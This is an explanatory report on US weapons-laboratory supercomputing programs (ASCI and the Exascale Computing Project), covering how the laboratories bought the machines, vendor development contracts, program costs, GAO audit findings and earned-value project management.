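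In 2003 the most capable machine ran at 20 teraFLOP/s, and the weapons scientists wanted about twice as much capacity as they had. The shortage was likely to get worse. Los Alamos and Livermore estimated that they would need 565 teraFLOP/s in 2006, but all the computers planned for that year would provide only 160. These estimates came from discussions with the designers who would use the machines, and the study acknowledged that their accuracy was hard to judge.

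The study then examined the effects of cutting the next year's budget for new machines by about a quarter. Delaying the few jobs that needed 100 teraFLOP/s posed a moderate risk. The lack of capacity posed a high risk, because it could delay work on particular weapons or lead cautious managers to spend $50 million to $100 million on precautions that a timely simulation might have shown were unnecessary. The study recommended buying more capacity as soon as possible and found that clusters of ordinary processors could largely provide it.

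Capacity matters so much because scientists learn from simulations by comparing many runs. One enormous calculation gives one answer and can take months. To find out which features of a weapon matter, a designer needs to run many similar calculations, changing one or a few things each time. The laboratories were also trying to reproduce many past nuclear tests with one consistent set of physics, without adjusting it for each test. That could mean simulating hundreds of tests, with many runs for each.

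The laboratories still needed at least one very fast machine to check their simulations. The usual check is to repeat a simulation with smaller cells and see whether the answer changes. Even a modest improvement in resolution takes much more arithmetic, so checking requires a considerably more powerful computer than everyday work does.

Scientists can sometimes find out how much computing is enough by shrinking a simulation's cells until the answer stops changing. In one set of weapons calculations, the answer settled after they repeatedly halved the cells' width, but they had kept the depth the same. Other parts of a weapon simulation have no single setting to adjust in this way. The burning of high explosive, for example, may involve thousands of chemical species, and it is hard to know how many a code can safely leave out. Schwitters and colleagues concluded that nobody could name a level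 of computing that would certainly be sufficient. They expected the most demanding jobs to need a petaFLOP/s within ten years, and more after that.

Some of the demand for computing came from military policy, which required weapons to work after exposure to extreme cold, for instance, and close to other nuclear explosions. Some of these requirements dated from the Cold War, and the study suggested reviewing whether they were still worth the cost. Simple temperature controls might remove the need to show that a very cold weapon would work. Relaxing a requirement could free up computing time, just as buying another machine would.

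ECP's managers instead set their main target as a 50-fold gain in the performance of a group of scientific codes, compared with the leading machines of the mid-2010s, which ran at roughly 10 to 20 petaFLOP/s. Each code had its own figure of merit, a formula for how much useful simulation it did per unit of time. This was a better measure than peak speed, because a code that left most of the processors idle would score badly. But 50 was roughly the step from 20 petaFLOP/s to one exaFLOP/s, and no single decision depended on reaching it. A climate or materials code that ran 40 times faster would still have been very useful, and its users were not about to lose the only people who could check the results.

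## How the laboratories bought computers that did not yet exist

When ASCI began in 1995, no company sold a computer a hundredth as fast as the program's goal of 100 teraFLOP/s. The fastest computer in the world, a Fujitsu machine at Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory, ran Linpack at 170 gigaFLOP/s. So the weapons laboratories had to sign contracts for computers that nobody had designed yet, and agree in advance who would bear the cost if a machine arrived late or ran too slowly.

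The goal came from a 1994 calculation by two Livermore scientists, Randy Christensen and Charlie McMillan. Larzelere reproduces the calculation, which clears up the puzzle in GAO's figures by showing that the factor of 100,000 was the total increase, including the third dimension. Christensen and McMillan calculated that the laboratories would need 167 teraFLOP/s to finish such a simulation in 100 hours. Los Alamos and Sandia later confirmed the result, and ASCI settled on 100 teraFLOP/s after allowing for more efficient programs.

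Over the next few years the laboratories developed a routine for buying such machines:

1. The three laboratories agree on what they need, so that companies deal with one customer.
2. They publish a request for proposals, the document that invites companies to bid. It sets a few firm minimums and a longer list of targets, which bidders can trade against each other to stay within the budget.
3. Experts from the laboratories and DOE compare the bids, choose a company and negotiate the price, the schedule and the remedy for failure.
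4. The company installs a small early system, and programmers start adapting their codes to it.
5. A year or more later, the company delivers the full machine.
6. The laboratory tests it. If it falls short, the contract may require more hardware, new terms or a lower price.

### ASCI Red

The first such purchase was rushed. On January 5, 1995, Gil Weigand, who led ASCI at DOE headquarters, told the laboratories' computing directors that the first machine would go to Sandia. Ed Barsis of Sandia had proposed a computer that would pass one teraFLOP/s on Linpack before the end of 1996, about seven times the speed of Sandia's best. The directors from Los Alamos and Livermore were stunned, because their laboratories had relied much more than Sandia on nuclear tests and both had expected to go first.

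ASCI would not have a budget until November, so DOE found $15 million in a program for transferring laboratory technology to American companies. The program's rules required that the spending help industry as well as the weapons program, and ASCI's staff persuaded DOE's financial managers that a teraFLOP/s computer would help both.

The laboratories released their request for proposals on April 4 and gave companies 30 days to answer. Reviewers read the bids in the week of May 15, the laboratories chose Intel after talks in early June, and the Secretary of Energy announced the contract on September 7.

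Intel's design used 9,216 Pentium Pro processors, the chip used in the most powerful desktop computers of the time. Each had its own memory, so a processor that needed data from another had to request it over the network and wait for the reply. The new parts were the network and the software that kept thousands of chips working together. Many people doubted that the design would work on a useful problem, and the trade publication HPCwire ran a parody in which the machine ended up abandoned in a museum.

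Intel assembled and tested the computer in stages. In October 1996, 11 of the planned 85 cabinets reached 208 gigaFLOP/s, already a world record. On December 4, less than four weeks before the deadline, the machine passed one teraFLOP/s at Intel's plant. Intel then shipped it to Albuquerque, where it ran Linpack at 1.338 teraFLOP/s in June 1997.

Barsis told Larzelere that the contract obliged Intel to keep delivering hardware until the machine met its specification. This put the risk of a slow machine on Intel. It would have helped less if the machine had kept breaking down or the software had not worked, since adding processors can make both problems worse. Sandia also ordered a larger network than the first processors needed, which let it install faster processors in 1999. The upgrade raised Red's peak speed to 3.15 teraFLOP/s, and Sandia kept using the machine until 2005.

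Intel left the supercomputer business within a year of delivering Red because it was competing with the computer makers that bought its processors. Red was a very good machine, but Sandia now had no supplier for its successor. In 2004 Sandia hired Cray to build one, Red Storm, with a similar design but with AMD processors instead of Intel's.

### Two Blue machines

Los Alamos and Livermore agreed that Red's design could work but doubted that enough other customers would buy it. They preferred to connect many smaller computers, each with several processors sharing one memory, because they thought companies could sell such computers more widely. At a meeting in March 1995, Barsis drew Sandia's design on a whiteboard in red marker and a Livermore manager drew the alternative in blue. ASCI named the machines after the markers.

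The February 1996 request for ASCI Blue specified a computer with a peak of about three teraFLOP/s. The machine had to sustain one teraFLOP/s on a program that simulated fluid flow, which resembled the weapons codes more closely than the Linpack benchmark did. Much of the rest was negotiable. The winning bidder would first install a small system, then update it, and deliver the full machine about two years later.

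Two bids stood out. IBM offered a larger version of a product it already sold. Silicon Graphics (SGI), which had just bought the struggling Cray Research, offered a machine in which up to 4,096 processors would share a single memory, so programmers would not have had to write instructions for passing messages between processors, a large part of the work of using a parallel machine. Most people at Livermore wanted SGI's computer. David Cooper, the laboratory's new head of computing, argued for IBM's because Livermore needed a machine that was sure to work.

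ASCI had budgeted for one computer but bought two. SGI built Blue Mountain for Los Alamos, and IBM built Blue Pacific for Livermore. ASCI bought both partly to avoid depending on a single company. But in 1995 no network was secure enough for weapons scientists at one laboratory to work productively on the other's machine, so each laboratory would have wanted its own even if ASCI had been certain of the technology.

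Both designs changed before delivery. SGI built Blue Mountain as 48 separate computers with 128 processors each, joined by an ordinary high-speed network, instead of the planned machine with a single shared memory. IBM had planned eight processors for each shared memory but delivered four. Both companies finished in early 1999. Larzelere writes that both machines exceeded three teraFLOP/s on Linpack, but also gives their TOP500 results for November 1999 as 2.1 teraFLOP/s for Blue Pacific and 1.6 for Blue Mountain. The higher figure is probably the theoretical peak.

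Under a rigid contract, Los Alamos could have refused a machine without the main feature of the winning bid. But it would then have had no computer, and SGI might have had no reason to build another. The flexible targets let the laboratory accept a less ambitious machine, but they also let a bidder win by promising features it would not have to deliver.

### Purple and BlueGene/L

By 2002, when the laboratories asked for bids on ASC Purple, the 100-teraFLOP/s machine, they had become better at specifying what they wanted. A company can reach a high peak speed cheaply by connecting many processors to too little memory, so the laboratories set minimums in proportion to speed. For each FLOP/s, the machine needed at least half a byte of memory and 20 bytes of disk space, and there were similar rules for how fast data had to move. At 100 teraFLOP/s, that works out to 50 terabytes of memory and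 two petabytes of disk, very close to what IBM delivered.

The contract handled failure differently from Red's. If IBM could not meet its obligations, the company and the laboratory would renegotiate the work and, if necessary, the price. If the talks failed, either side could withdraw without heavy penalties. Mark Seager, who negotiated for Livermore, called this "partnership language" and told Larzelere that it let the two sides deal with very difficult problems as they came up. A supplier that faces ruin if it misses a target will either refuse to bid or charge a great deal for the risk. But a clause like this gives the government less protection, and it depends on a customer who understands the technology well enough to tell a real obstacle from an excuse. Livermore had people with that knowledge, who reviewed IBM's progress every week, and a named person was responsible for each risk.

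Livermore commissioned Larzelere's history, which relies heavily on interviews with participants. It is a good source on how the contracts worked but a weaker one on whether another approach would have been better.

BlueGene/L grew out of a concern about how much space and electricity supercomputers needed. Red had occupied 148 square meters. ASCI Q, which Los Alamos ordered in 2000, had a peak of 20 teraFLOP/s and filled 1,266 square meters. In response, ASCI set up a small research program to look for designs "not constrained by today's market forces". That year, Seager and a colleague visited IBM's research center to look at networks and heard about a computer IBM was designing for particle-physics calculations at Columbia University. The design used a huge number of slow, low-power processors. Seager thought ASCI should be interested in the whole machine.

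The other laboratories had doubts because nobody had programmed more than a few thousand processors, and BlueGene/L would need tens of thousands. An outside panel reviewed the design in early 2001 and supported research, but advised the program to aim for working applications before a full-size machine. Livermore signed a research contract that November without promising to buy anything. IBM then included a full-size BlueGene/L as an option in its bid for Purple, and in November 2002 DOE announced a $290 million contract for both machines.

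Livermore got that price partly because it had just ordered a large cluster of ordinary PC-type computers for its unclassified research, using non-ASCI money. The cluster reached 7.63 teraFLOP/s on Linpack in 2003 and ranked fifth in the world. Larzelere estimates from press releases that such clusters cost in the low tens of millions of dollars. IBM could see that the laboratory had a cheaper alternative for some of its work, and agreed to replace Purple's planned early system with a cluster. Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory together also persuaded IBM to make a less expensive building block for the main machine. Without these savings, budget cuts in 2003 might have forced Livermore to choose between Purple and BlueGene/L.

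Purple was due in October 2004 and reached Livermore in the summer of 2005. Part of the delay came from the contract talks, which ended about four months late. Existing weapons codes were easy to move to Purple because it resembled the earlier IBM machines. BlueGene/L, with 131,072 processors, ran Linpack at 280.6 teraFLOP/s that autumn. It was much faster and smaller than Purple, but it suited only problems that programmers could divide into very many nearly equal pieces.

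### The rule that companies must be able to sell it

ASCI's managers asked computer companies to build machines as large as they thought they could sell, and then paid to have them made larger. Reis believed the older practice of designing machines for the government had hurt the industry, because few other customers wanted them and their makers had too few buyers when defense spending fell. Within a year of ASCI's first workshop in 1994, four of the nine companies that attended had gone bankrupt or left the business.

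Purple and BlueGene/L cost far less for their speed than Japan's Earth Simulator, which NEC built for climate and earthquake research. The Earth Simulator reportedly cost $350 million for a peak of 40 teraFLOP/s in 2002. Three years later, the two American machines together cost $290 million for 460 teraFLOP/s, about one-fourteenth as much per teraFLOP/s. Normal progress in chips over three years would explain a factor of about four. The rest of the difference came from cheaper parts in the American machines and from Japan's decision to pay for fast memory and a network that connected every processor directly to every other.

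ASCI gave up those features. The memory and networks of commercial machines were too slow for many weapons codes, which is why Schwitters and colleagues found that some codes used only a few percent of the peak speed. Comparing machines by peak speed therefore exaggerates the savings from buying commercial ones. If a code ran at 10 percent of peak on a commercial machine and 40 percent on a specialized one, the commercial machine would have to cost less than a quarter as much for the same peak speed to be the better buy.

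The rule also tied the laboratories to decisions that companies made for other customers. Intel dropped Red's product line because of its processor business. IBM later ended the BlueGene line, which both Livermore and Argonne had supported from early on. A laboratory that owns the only machine of its kind can lose its supplier, but so can one that buys something close to a commercial product, because the company may decide that the product doesn't sell well enough.

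### Paying for development before the purchase

Designing a processor takes many years, so a purchase contract comes too late to influence the basic design. DOE therefore used separate vendor development contracts, which pay a company to develop technology it would not otherwise build. ASCI began doing this in 1997 under the name PathForward. One of the first contracts paid for improvements to a network made by Quadrics, and later ones supported Lustre, a system for storing files across thousands of disks. Livermore's PC cluster used both.

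DOE started ten years before the first exascale machine appeared. The Exascale Computing Project's *"Forward" Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes five rounds of awards, the last of which reused the PathForward name.

| Program | Awards announced | DOE funding (millions of dollars) | Companies | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastForward 1 | 2012 | 62.5 | AMD, IBM, Intel, NVIDIA, Whamcloud | Processors, memory and storage |
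| DesignForward 1 | 2013 | 25.4 | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel, NVIDIA | Networks |
| FastForward 2 | 2014 | 99.2 | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel, NVIDIA | Memory and the design of each node (one of the small computers that make up the machine) |
| DesignForward 2 | 2015 | 10 | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel | Whole systems |
| PathForward | 2017 | more than 260 | AMD, Cray, HPE, IBM, Intel, NVIDIA | Turning the designs into products |

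DOE paid at most 60 percent of the cost and the companies paid the rest, which came to more than $170 million over three years in PathForward. In return, the companies kept the intellectual property. Hal Finkel, a DOE research director, said the department wanted technology that was "first of a kind but not one of a kind", so that other customers would buy it too.

Laboratory staff worked with each company and tracked its milestones. They could not hand over complete scientific codes, which might be classified or run to a million lines, so they wrote proxy apps, short programs that imitate the most time-consuming part of a code. The companies' engineers ran these on simulations of their unfinished chips to see, for example, whether a processor would spend most of its time waiting for memory. In this process, called co-design, the laboratories and companies adapted the scientific codes and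 the hardware to each other while both could still change.

ECP made PathForward's milestones one of its key performance parameters, the numerical targets by which DOE would judge the project complete. *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin 2024) reports that the companies had to meet at least 214 of 267 milestones and met them all. This is good evidence of careful management but weaker evidence that the work was worth buying, since a company can complete every milestone on a technology that nobody uses. IBM and NVIDIA completed theirs, but none of the three exascale machines has an IBM or NVIDIA processor.

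Several other technologies did reach the machines. FastForward supported the early research on AMD's processors and nodes for Frontier and El Capitan. El Capitan's main chip, the MI300A, combines a general-purpose processor with a graphics processor (GPU), which does many similar calculations at once. AMD's engineers first worked out the concept under the FastForward and DesignForward contracts. Cray developed its Slingshot network under DesignForward and PathForward, and all three machines use it. Aurora also uses DAOS, a storage system that Intel developed partly with money from these programs.

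The companies shared a power target of at most 20 megawatts per exaFLOP/s. The Exascale Computing Project reports 14.5 for Frontier, while the Linpack speed and power in the TOP500 list give about 18. The project's figure is probably lower because it uses peak speed. The TOP500 figures give about 16 for El Capitan and about 38 for Aurora. AMD's machines, Frontier and El Capitan, met the target on either measure, while Intel's Aurora used nearly twice the limit.

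DOE wanted to keep several suppliers in competition. It managed this for processors, but its choices for the rest of the machine narrowed. HPE bought Cray in 2019, combining two of the six PathForward companies, and then supplied the cabinets and the Slingshot network for all three exascale computers. A serious fault in Slingshot would have affected all three.

### Aurora

Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore bought their machines jointly under the name CORAL. Sharing a request for proposals saved each laboratory some work, gave companies a larger order to compete for, and let DOE deliberately choose different designs. Oak Ridge's Summit and Livermore's Sierra combined IBM processors with NVIDIA GPUs, and TOP500's *Retooled Aurora Supercomputer Will Be America's First Exascale System* describes Argonne's Aurora as the counterweight to them.

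The original Aurora, announced in April 2015, was to cost $200 million, arrive at the end of 2018 and have a peak of 180 petaFLOP/s. Intel would supply about 50,000 of its planned Knights Hill processors, each with many small cores, and Cray would build the system.

Neither the processor nor the machine appeared. According to WikiChip, Intel canceled Knights Hill in November 2017 and said that Aurora would arrive in 2021 as an exascale computer with an entirely new design. The Next Platform (2023), a trade publication, dates the cancellation to 2018 and attributes it to the difficulty of coordinating so many nodes, the growing demand to run AI, and Intel's trouble with a new manufacturing process. The Next Platform had earlier estimated that the design would need 250,000 nodes to reach one exaFLOP/s, so it would also have been hard to scale up.

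DOE kept its supplier, and the parties extended the existing contract by three years and raised the target, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Aurora to become America's first exascale HPC system coming 2021*. In 2019 the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility announced that Intel and Cray would deliver a sustained exaFLOP/s by the end of 2021. The price had risen to $500 million.

The new design depended on a GPU called Ponte Vecchio, although Intel had never sold a GPU for large scientific computers. In July 2020 Intel said its next manufacturing process was late and the GPU would be delayed by at least a year. DOE then confirmed that Frontier would be the first exascale supercomputer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *DOE confirms Aurora delayed, Frontier will be first exascale supercomputer*. While Argonne waited for Aurora, it installed a smaller computer, Polaris, with NVIDIA and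 AMD chips.

Intel bore some of the cost of Aurora, its supercomputer for Argonne. The company's 2021 results mentioned a "one-time Intel Federal charge", named after the subsidiary that held the contract. AnandTech's *Intel Reports Q4 2021 and FY 2021 Earnings* interpreted this as penalty payments to the government for Aurora, in effect a partial refund. The Next Platform puts the write-off at $300 million and makes an informed guess that Argonne ended up paying only $200 million.

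Workers installed the last of Aurora's 10,624 nodes in June 2023, four and a half years after the original date. Each GPU ran at 31.5 teraFLOP/s instead of the advertised 52, which reduced the combined peak of the machine's 63,744 GPUs from 3.3 exaFLOP/s to 2.0. Aurora passed one exaFLOP/s on Linpack in May 2024, using 87 percent of the machine, while Argonne's staff were still dealing with network and file storage problems.

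If The Next Platform is right about the price, Argonne got eleven times the peak speed of the first design for the same money. But the full machine came too late for ECP's software teams, who got access in November 2023, four months before the project's technical work ended. Diachin reports that 16 Office of Science applications met their targets, all of them on Frontier. DOE's decision to buy from two suppliers protected the project better than any penalty clause, because a refund could not make up for the teams' lost time.

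By the time Aurora was delivered, Intel had canceled the next GPU in the series and planned a rather different one, so Argonne's programmers could not be sure that code tuned for Aurora would suit a later machine. The Next Platform wrote that Argonne had been "burned" three times, once when IBM ended BlueGene and twice by Intel.

### Whether public money created the technology

DOE and the companies say these contracts helped create commercial technology. The record supports this fairly clearly for Slingshot. DOE paid for part of the design, Cray and then HPE turned it into a product, and HPE has used it in large computers in the United States and Europe. Diachin also points out that AMD's GPUs powered seven of the world's 20 most energy-efficient supercomputers in 2024.

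It is much harder to establish what the companies would have done without the money. Cray's main business was supercomputers, and it would have needed a new network sooner or later. AMD already made both general-purpose processors and GPUs. Recipients often say the money led them to do work sooner. Matthew Bolitho of NVIDIA said that PathForward gave the company "a mandate to do work now on technologies that we were thinking about" for later. Scott Pakin of Los Alamos, who worked on the programs for DOE, thought that large vendors explored ideas earlier than planned, while some smaller ones tried ideas they might never have tried otherwise.

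These statements are plausible, but the people who made them all worked for DOE, its laboratories or the companies it paid, so they had an interest in the answer. None of them compares the funded projects with similar work that DOE turned down. The cost-sharing rule doesn't settle the matter either. A company that has to put up 40 percent of the cost is unlikely to propose something useless, but it will also tend to propose work that it already half intended to do.

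The older cases are also mixed. The IBM research that led to BlueGene/L was under way before ASCI's managers heard of it, although nobody else had offered to pay for a machine of that size. By 2005, clusters running the free operating system Linux made up 72 percent of the TOP500 list. Bo Ewald, who had run Cray Research and then headed a company that sold such clusters, credited ASCI with showing customers that groups of small computers could solve big problems. But two NASA researchers had begun building Linux clusters in 1994, with 16 processors and an ordinary office network, and falling PC prices would have made the idea attractive anyway. ASCI contributed more specifically by paying for parts that large clusters lacked, such as better networks and the Lustre file system.

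Aurora's GPU is the case where public demand most clearly shaped a product. *Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers from Argonne, Intel and HPE, states that Intel designed the GPU from the start for the machine's requirements. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and AMD-Powered Polaris Supercomputer* adds that Intel spent a year developing a component that speeds up communication within the machine, at DOE's request. But Intel then canceled the chip's planned successor. AMD's chips have done much better commercially, but AMD had so many other reasons to build them that it is harder to tell how much DOE's spending contributed to their success.

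Bringing technology forward by a few years was worth a lot to ASCI because of its deadline. For ECP, the value of getting AMD's processors or Slingshot early depends on what scientists were able to do with the extra time.

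## What the programs cost and how spending was controlled

New computers took only about 15 percent of ASCI's budget. In 1999 DOE expected to spend $5.2 billion on the program over the fiscal years 1996 to 2004 (a US fiscal year begins the previous October). GAO broke the estimate down like this:

| Item | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software and infrastructure | 3,937 | 75% |
| Computers | 776 | 15% |
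| New buildings | 251 | 5% |
| University research | 218 | 4% |
| Coordination between the laboratories | 60 | 1% |

The $776 million covered ASCI Red, the two Blue machines and three larger computers still to come, up to the 100-teraFLOP/s one.

"Software and infrastructure" covered much more than writing weapons codes. In its more detailed request for fiscal 1999, DOE asked for $516 million, including $152 million for the codes and $156 million for "stockpile computing", which seems to have been mainly the laboratories' existing computer centers. Another $105 million was for tools, networks, storage and displays. The request included $13 million, or 2.5 percent, for checking that the codes worked as intended and agreed with reality. That looks small for a program meant to make up for the loss of nuclear tests, although the experiments that supplied measurements for these checks had separate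 budgets.

Between 1995 and 1999, DOE raised its estimate of the program's cost for 1996 to 2001 from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion. Officials told GAO that the main reason was the zero-yield test ban, after which they planned for a 100,000-fold increase in computing power instead of 1,000-fold, with a factor of ten coming from better software.

DOE also admitted that it had trouble estimating the cost of things nobody had built before. It had not budgeted for the second Blue machine, and the pair cost almost $220 million. It had also underestimated the cost of the equipment and software that designers needed to view three-dimensional results, which would come to more than $87 million from 1999 to 2004. The second machine, at about $110 million, and the viewing equipment and software together explain less than a fifth of the $1.2 billion increase. The larger goal presumably explains most of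 the rest, but DOE did not keep the project-level cost records needed to confirm this.

### The exascale bill

ECP's total budget was $1,812.3 million, according to Diachin. That budget did not cover the three computers. DOE valued the Frontier contract at more than $600 million when it announced the purchase in 2019, and Aurora's revised price was $500 million, before any refund from Intel. El Capitan would cost $600 million, according to GAO's *NNSA Could Improve Program Management Processes for System Acquisitions* (2021). ECP and the three machines therefore cost about $3.5 billion.

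GAO's *Advances Made Towards Implementing the National Strategy* (2021) reports that DOE obligated, or made binding commitments to spend, $2.2 billion for exascale computing from 2016 to 2020. This total covers ECP, some separate work on scientific codes, and the machines and their sites, so adding it to the $3.5 billion would count several years of spending twice. By 2020, Congress had provided $897 million for the machines: $480 million for Aurora, $338 million for Frontier and $79 million for El Capitan. That leaves roughly $1.3 billion for everything else.

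The costs of ASCI and the exascale effort are easier to compare after adjusting for inflation. US consumer prices have risen by about 90 percent since 2000, near the middle of ASCI's first decade, and by more than 25 percent since 2020.

| Program | Period | Cost at the time (billions of dollars) | Rough cost in 2026 dollars (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI, including its computers | 1996 to 2004 | 5.2 (estimated in 1999) | 10 |
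| ECP alone | 2016 to 2024 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| ECP and the three exascale computers | 2016 to 2024 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

ASCI's total is more than twice the exascale total, but it covers more. It includes most of the work on new weapons codes and probably the running of existing computer centers. The exascale total leaves out much of NNSA's work on its codes, as well as the electricity and staff needed to run the three machines.

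The weapons laboratories also have to keep buying computers. The El Capitan audit includes an NNSA list of 13 major machines acquired since 1996, and those since retired had lasted between four and nine years. El Capitan cost more than the previous three purchases combined, which totaled $473 million. It was 3.5 times the price of Sierra, its predecessor at Livermore, but GAO reports an NNSA estimate that a detailed simulation of a whole weapon would take 16 to 32 days instead of 259, making it 8 to 16 times as fast.

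ASC, the permanent program that ASCI became, pays for these machines. In fiscal 2020 it received about 6 percent of NNSA's roughly $12.5 billion in weapons funding, or about $750 million. After inflation, that was somewhat less than the $692 million DOE had requested for ASCI in fiscal 2000, which would be about $1 billion in 2020 prices.

### What the auditors found in the 1990s

DOE spent about $826 million to acquire and run supercomputers from 1994 to 1997. In 1998 GAO found that the national laboratories were using only about 59 percent of their supercomputing capacity and missing chances to share it. GAO's 1999 testimony to Congress, *Problems in the Management and Use of Supercomputers*, repeated this finding and added that DOE already had about 17 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity and planned to nearly triple its capacity within three years.

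A computer that runs very large jobs has to stand partly idle while enough processors become free for the next one, so the 1998 finding does not mean that 41 percent of the money was wasted. The weapons laboratories also lacked a secure network good enough for sharing, and by 2003 they were short of computing time. Still, the finding was a good reason for DOE to ask whether one laboratory's spare capacity could meet another's needs before buying more.

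The following year's audit of ASCI found a more basic problem. DOE and the laboratories had hundreds of milestones but often could not say what meeting one involved. For example, a milestone called "micro-aging" was due in 1997. Los Alamos officials told GAO they had never heard of it but thought it was Sandia's job. Sandia officials agreed it was theirs and believed they had met it, but they could not say exactly what the work was supposed to include and thought the other two laboratories might have been responsible for part of it.

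Delays also did not always show up in official progress reports. One Sandia project, which was building a common framework for the laboratory's other simulation software, was six months late and holding up other projects. Its records accurately showed that it had met nearly all its milestones, but nobody had set milestones for some important tasks. In March 1999 Sandia officials said half of their software projects were behind schedule.

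Hardware was easier to check because the contracts specified tests, but DOE's public claims could still mislead. DOE announced that the Blue Mountain computer at Los Alamos had set a world record for sustained speed. GAO found that the record came from a much easier test than the one in the contract, and that the contract's test would have given half the speed. The computer had also not yet passed all its acceptance tests.

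DOE's control of costs was weak too. It checked each laboratory's spending every month but did not compare the cost of individual projects with their budgets. DOE said it relied on the laboratories to do that, but a manager at one laboratory told the auditors that the laboratory tracked only the projects' technical progress.

GAO made three recommendations. DOE accepted the first, to set up a proper system of planning and progress reports. It rejected the second, to designate ASCI a "strategic system", which would have brought oversight from the top of the department. DOE said this would duplicate existing reviews. It also rejected the third, to track costs by project, arguing that its financial system was good enough and that research in a fast-changing industry needed some freedom to move money around. GAO agreed about the need for flexibility but did not think it justified such loose oversight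 of a $5 billion program.

Afterwards, DOE defined what counted as meeting each critical milestone, produced yearly plans for the whole program, and began quarterly progress reports. GAO's website now marks all three recommendations "Closed – Implemented", but its notes on the other two record DOE's disagreement and no action on either.

ASCI delivered computers despite its poor records. Larzelere concludes that the program achieved all its major original goals within ten years. Anyone can check this for the machines by looking at their measured speeds, but it is harder to check for the software because the laboratories changed many software milestones without recording when or why.

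### Running research like a construction job

ECP's managers had much better records, because DOE funded ECP as a construction project. The department's rules for buildings and other large assets divide a project into stages, from establishing the need for it to declaring it finished, and officials must approve each one. Before the main work goes ahead, managers set a baseline for the work, schedule and cost, and then measure progress against it. ECP's managers set theirs in June 2019, about three years after the project began.

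Managers then track the work with earned-value management. As GAO's *EVM Process* explains, they divide the job into tasks, give each a schedule and a budget, and decide in advance how to measure completed work. A finished task "earns" the amount in its budget, regardless of what it actually cost.

Suppose a team has $1.2 million for a year's work, divided into 12 tasks of $100,000 each, one per month. After six months it has finished five tasks and spent $550,000. It should have completed $600,000 worth of work by then, but has earned only $500,000. Two ratios describe its position:

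- Schedule performance index: work earned ÷ work planned = 500,000 ÷ 600,000 ≈ 0.83
- Cost performance index: work earned ÷ money spent = 500,000 ÷ 550,000 ≈ 0.91

Both are below 1, so the team is behind schedule and has spent more than was budgeted for the work it has done. If it continues at the same rate, the year's work will cost about $1.32 million. But a manager who looked only at spending would see $550,000 spent out of a planned $600,000 and might think the team was saving money. DOE's monthly checks on ASCI had this weakness.

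Heroux (2023), who led ECP's software teams, describes in *Scalable Delivery of Scalable Libraries and Tools* how they planned about 300 activities a year. Each team began with a short paragraph for every future year. A few months before a year started, the team turned that year's paragraph into four to six activities, and it filled in the final details a few weeks before each activity began. This let the teams plan around computers whose designs were still changing.

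Project leaders reviewed the two ratios every month. A low score often meant that a team needed more money, more time or less work, and sometimes that it had lost an important member or had poor morale. Most teams' scores stayed very close to 1, but Heroux acknowledges that this could mean little. A team with a stable staff spends about the same on salaries every month, so its costs are easy to predict. The plans did not always describe features in detail, so a team could cut back an ambitious feature and still report it as finished.

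ECP therefore also used outside experts to check results. They reviewed the evidence that each scientific code had met its target, the code's developers answered their comments, and a federal official gave final approval. According to Diachin's timeline, this took 4 to 13 weeks per code. In April 2024, a review of the whole project concluded that it had met its targets, would finish within its budget and was ready to close.

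ECP finished with a cost index of 1.02 and a schedule index of 1.00. These are good results, but the schedule index measures progress against a revised plan, not the one managers had in 2019. By February 2024 they had made 366 formal changes to the baseline, adding $107.3 million of work. Of that, $58 million paid for two three-month extensions, mostly because the exascale computers became available later than expected. ECP had set aside money and time for such problems, and five months of the reserved time remained near the end.

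### What the rules cost the researchers

ECP's leaders thought this way of working was worth the trouble. Its former director, Kothe (2023), concluded in *Reflections on the Exascale Era* that research can be run as a project if managers are willing to change the plan often. Kothe (2025) described the benefits and problems more fully in *Exascale Computing Project*. Congress and the White House budget office liked that the project had measurable results, and stable funding over many years helped greatly, particularly for the teams writing scientific codes. The project's leaders could also move money between teams and draw on a reserve.

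The paperwork was a heavy burden, though. Kothe guesses that unnecessary procedures added about 10 percent to ECP's schedule and to its cost, which would be around $180 million. He also estimates that ECP saved 10 percent because it was exempt from some charges that DOE programs usually pay toward other research, so the two may roughly cancel out for the project itself. The exemption saved nothing for DOE as a whole, because it left less money for that other research. The leaders spent most of the two or three months before each major review preparing for it, and many teams found the early years painful. Diachin says that mixing construction money from the Office of Science with operating money from NNSA also caused difficulties, because the two had different overhead charges.

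The effect on long-term research may have been more serious. In 2016 and 2017 DOE moved a large amount of money from its computing research program into ECP. Both directors say that when ECP took over existing research programs, attention shifted from longer-term goals to short-term ones. An earned-value system encourages this shift, since a researcher who spends a year learning that an idea doesn't work may have no finished task to report.

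Fixed goals also made it hard for ECP to respond to AI. Its leaders needed six months to persuade DOE to let them start any formal work on it. They then set aside $500,000 for each of eight laboratories, $4 million in all, and let the laboratories organize the work. Kothe estimates that ECP spent less than 5 percent of its budget on AI, or under $90 million, and regrets not doing more. A small amount of added funding in the last months paid for four teams to try machine learning on problems such as choosing materials for fusion reactors.

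Turning to AI sooner would have taken money from the scientific codes ECP had promised to deliver, or required DOE to extend the project and increase its budget, as Kothe suggests it might have. Changing direction partway through would be a bigger problem for a state program to build AI, because the technology can change a great deal in the years between setting a baseline and finishing the work. Such a program could still use earned value for construction, computer purchases and data collection, where managers can define a finished task in advance. For research, it would probably do better to plan in detail only a few months ahead, as ECP's software teams did, and to keep a larger reserve.

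### Deciding what to buy

These methods help managers carry out a plan, but they don't help much with deciding whether the plan is the right one. For that, NNSA's rules require an analysis of alternatives, which compares the costs, risks and benefits of several ways to meet a need. Someone independent of the contractor that will run the project is supposed to do the analysis.

For El Capitan, Livermore did the analysis, with help from Los Alamos and Sandia, although it would also manage the purchase and house the machine. Livermore considered five options: doing nothing, renting cloud computing, upgrading existing computers, buying an ordinary commercial system, or buying a new high-performance computer. GAO found that NNSA had chosen the last option before the analysis began and that the selection criteria seemed to favor it. The cost estimates were incomplete and ignored inflation, and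 nobody on the team had a background in cost estimating.

Officials from NNSA and the laboratories said they had treated the analysis as a formality. They believed a waiver exempted them from doing one, and they said regular talks with suppliers had already convinced them that only an exascale machine would meet the need. Two outside experts later reviewed costs, but only those in the suppliers' bids for the chosen option.

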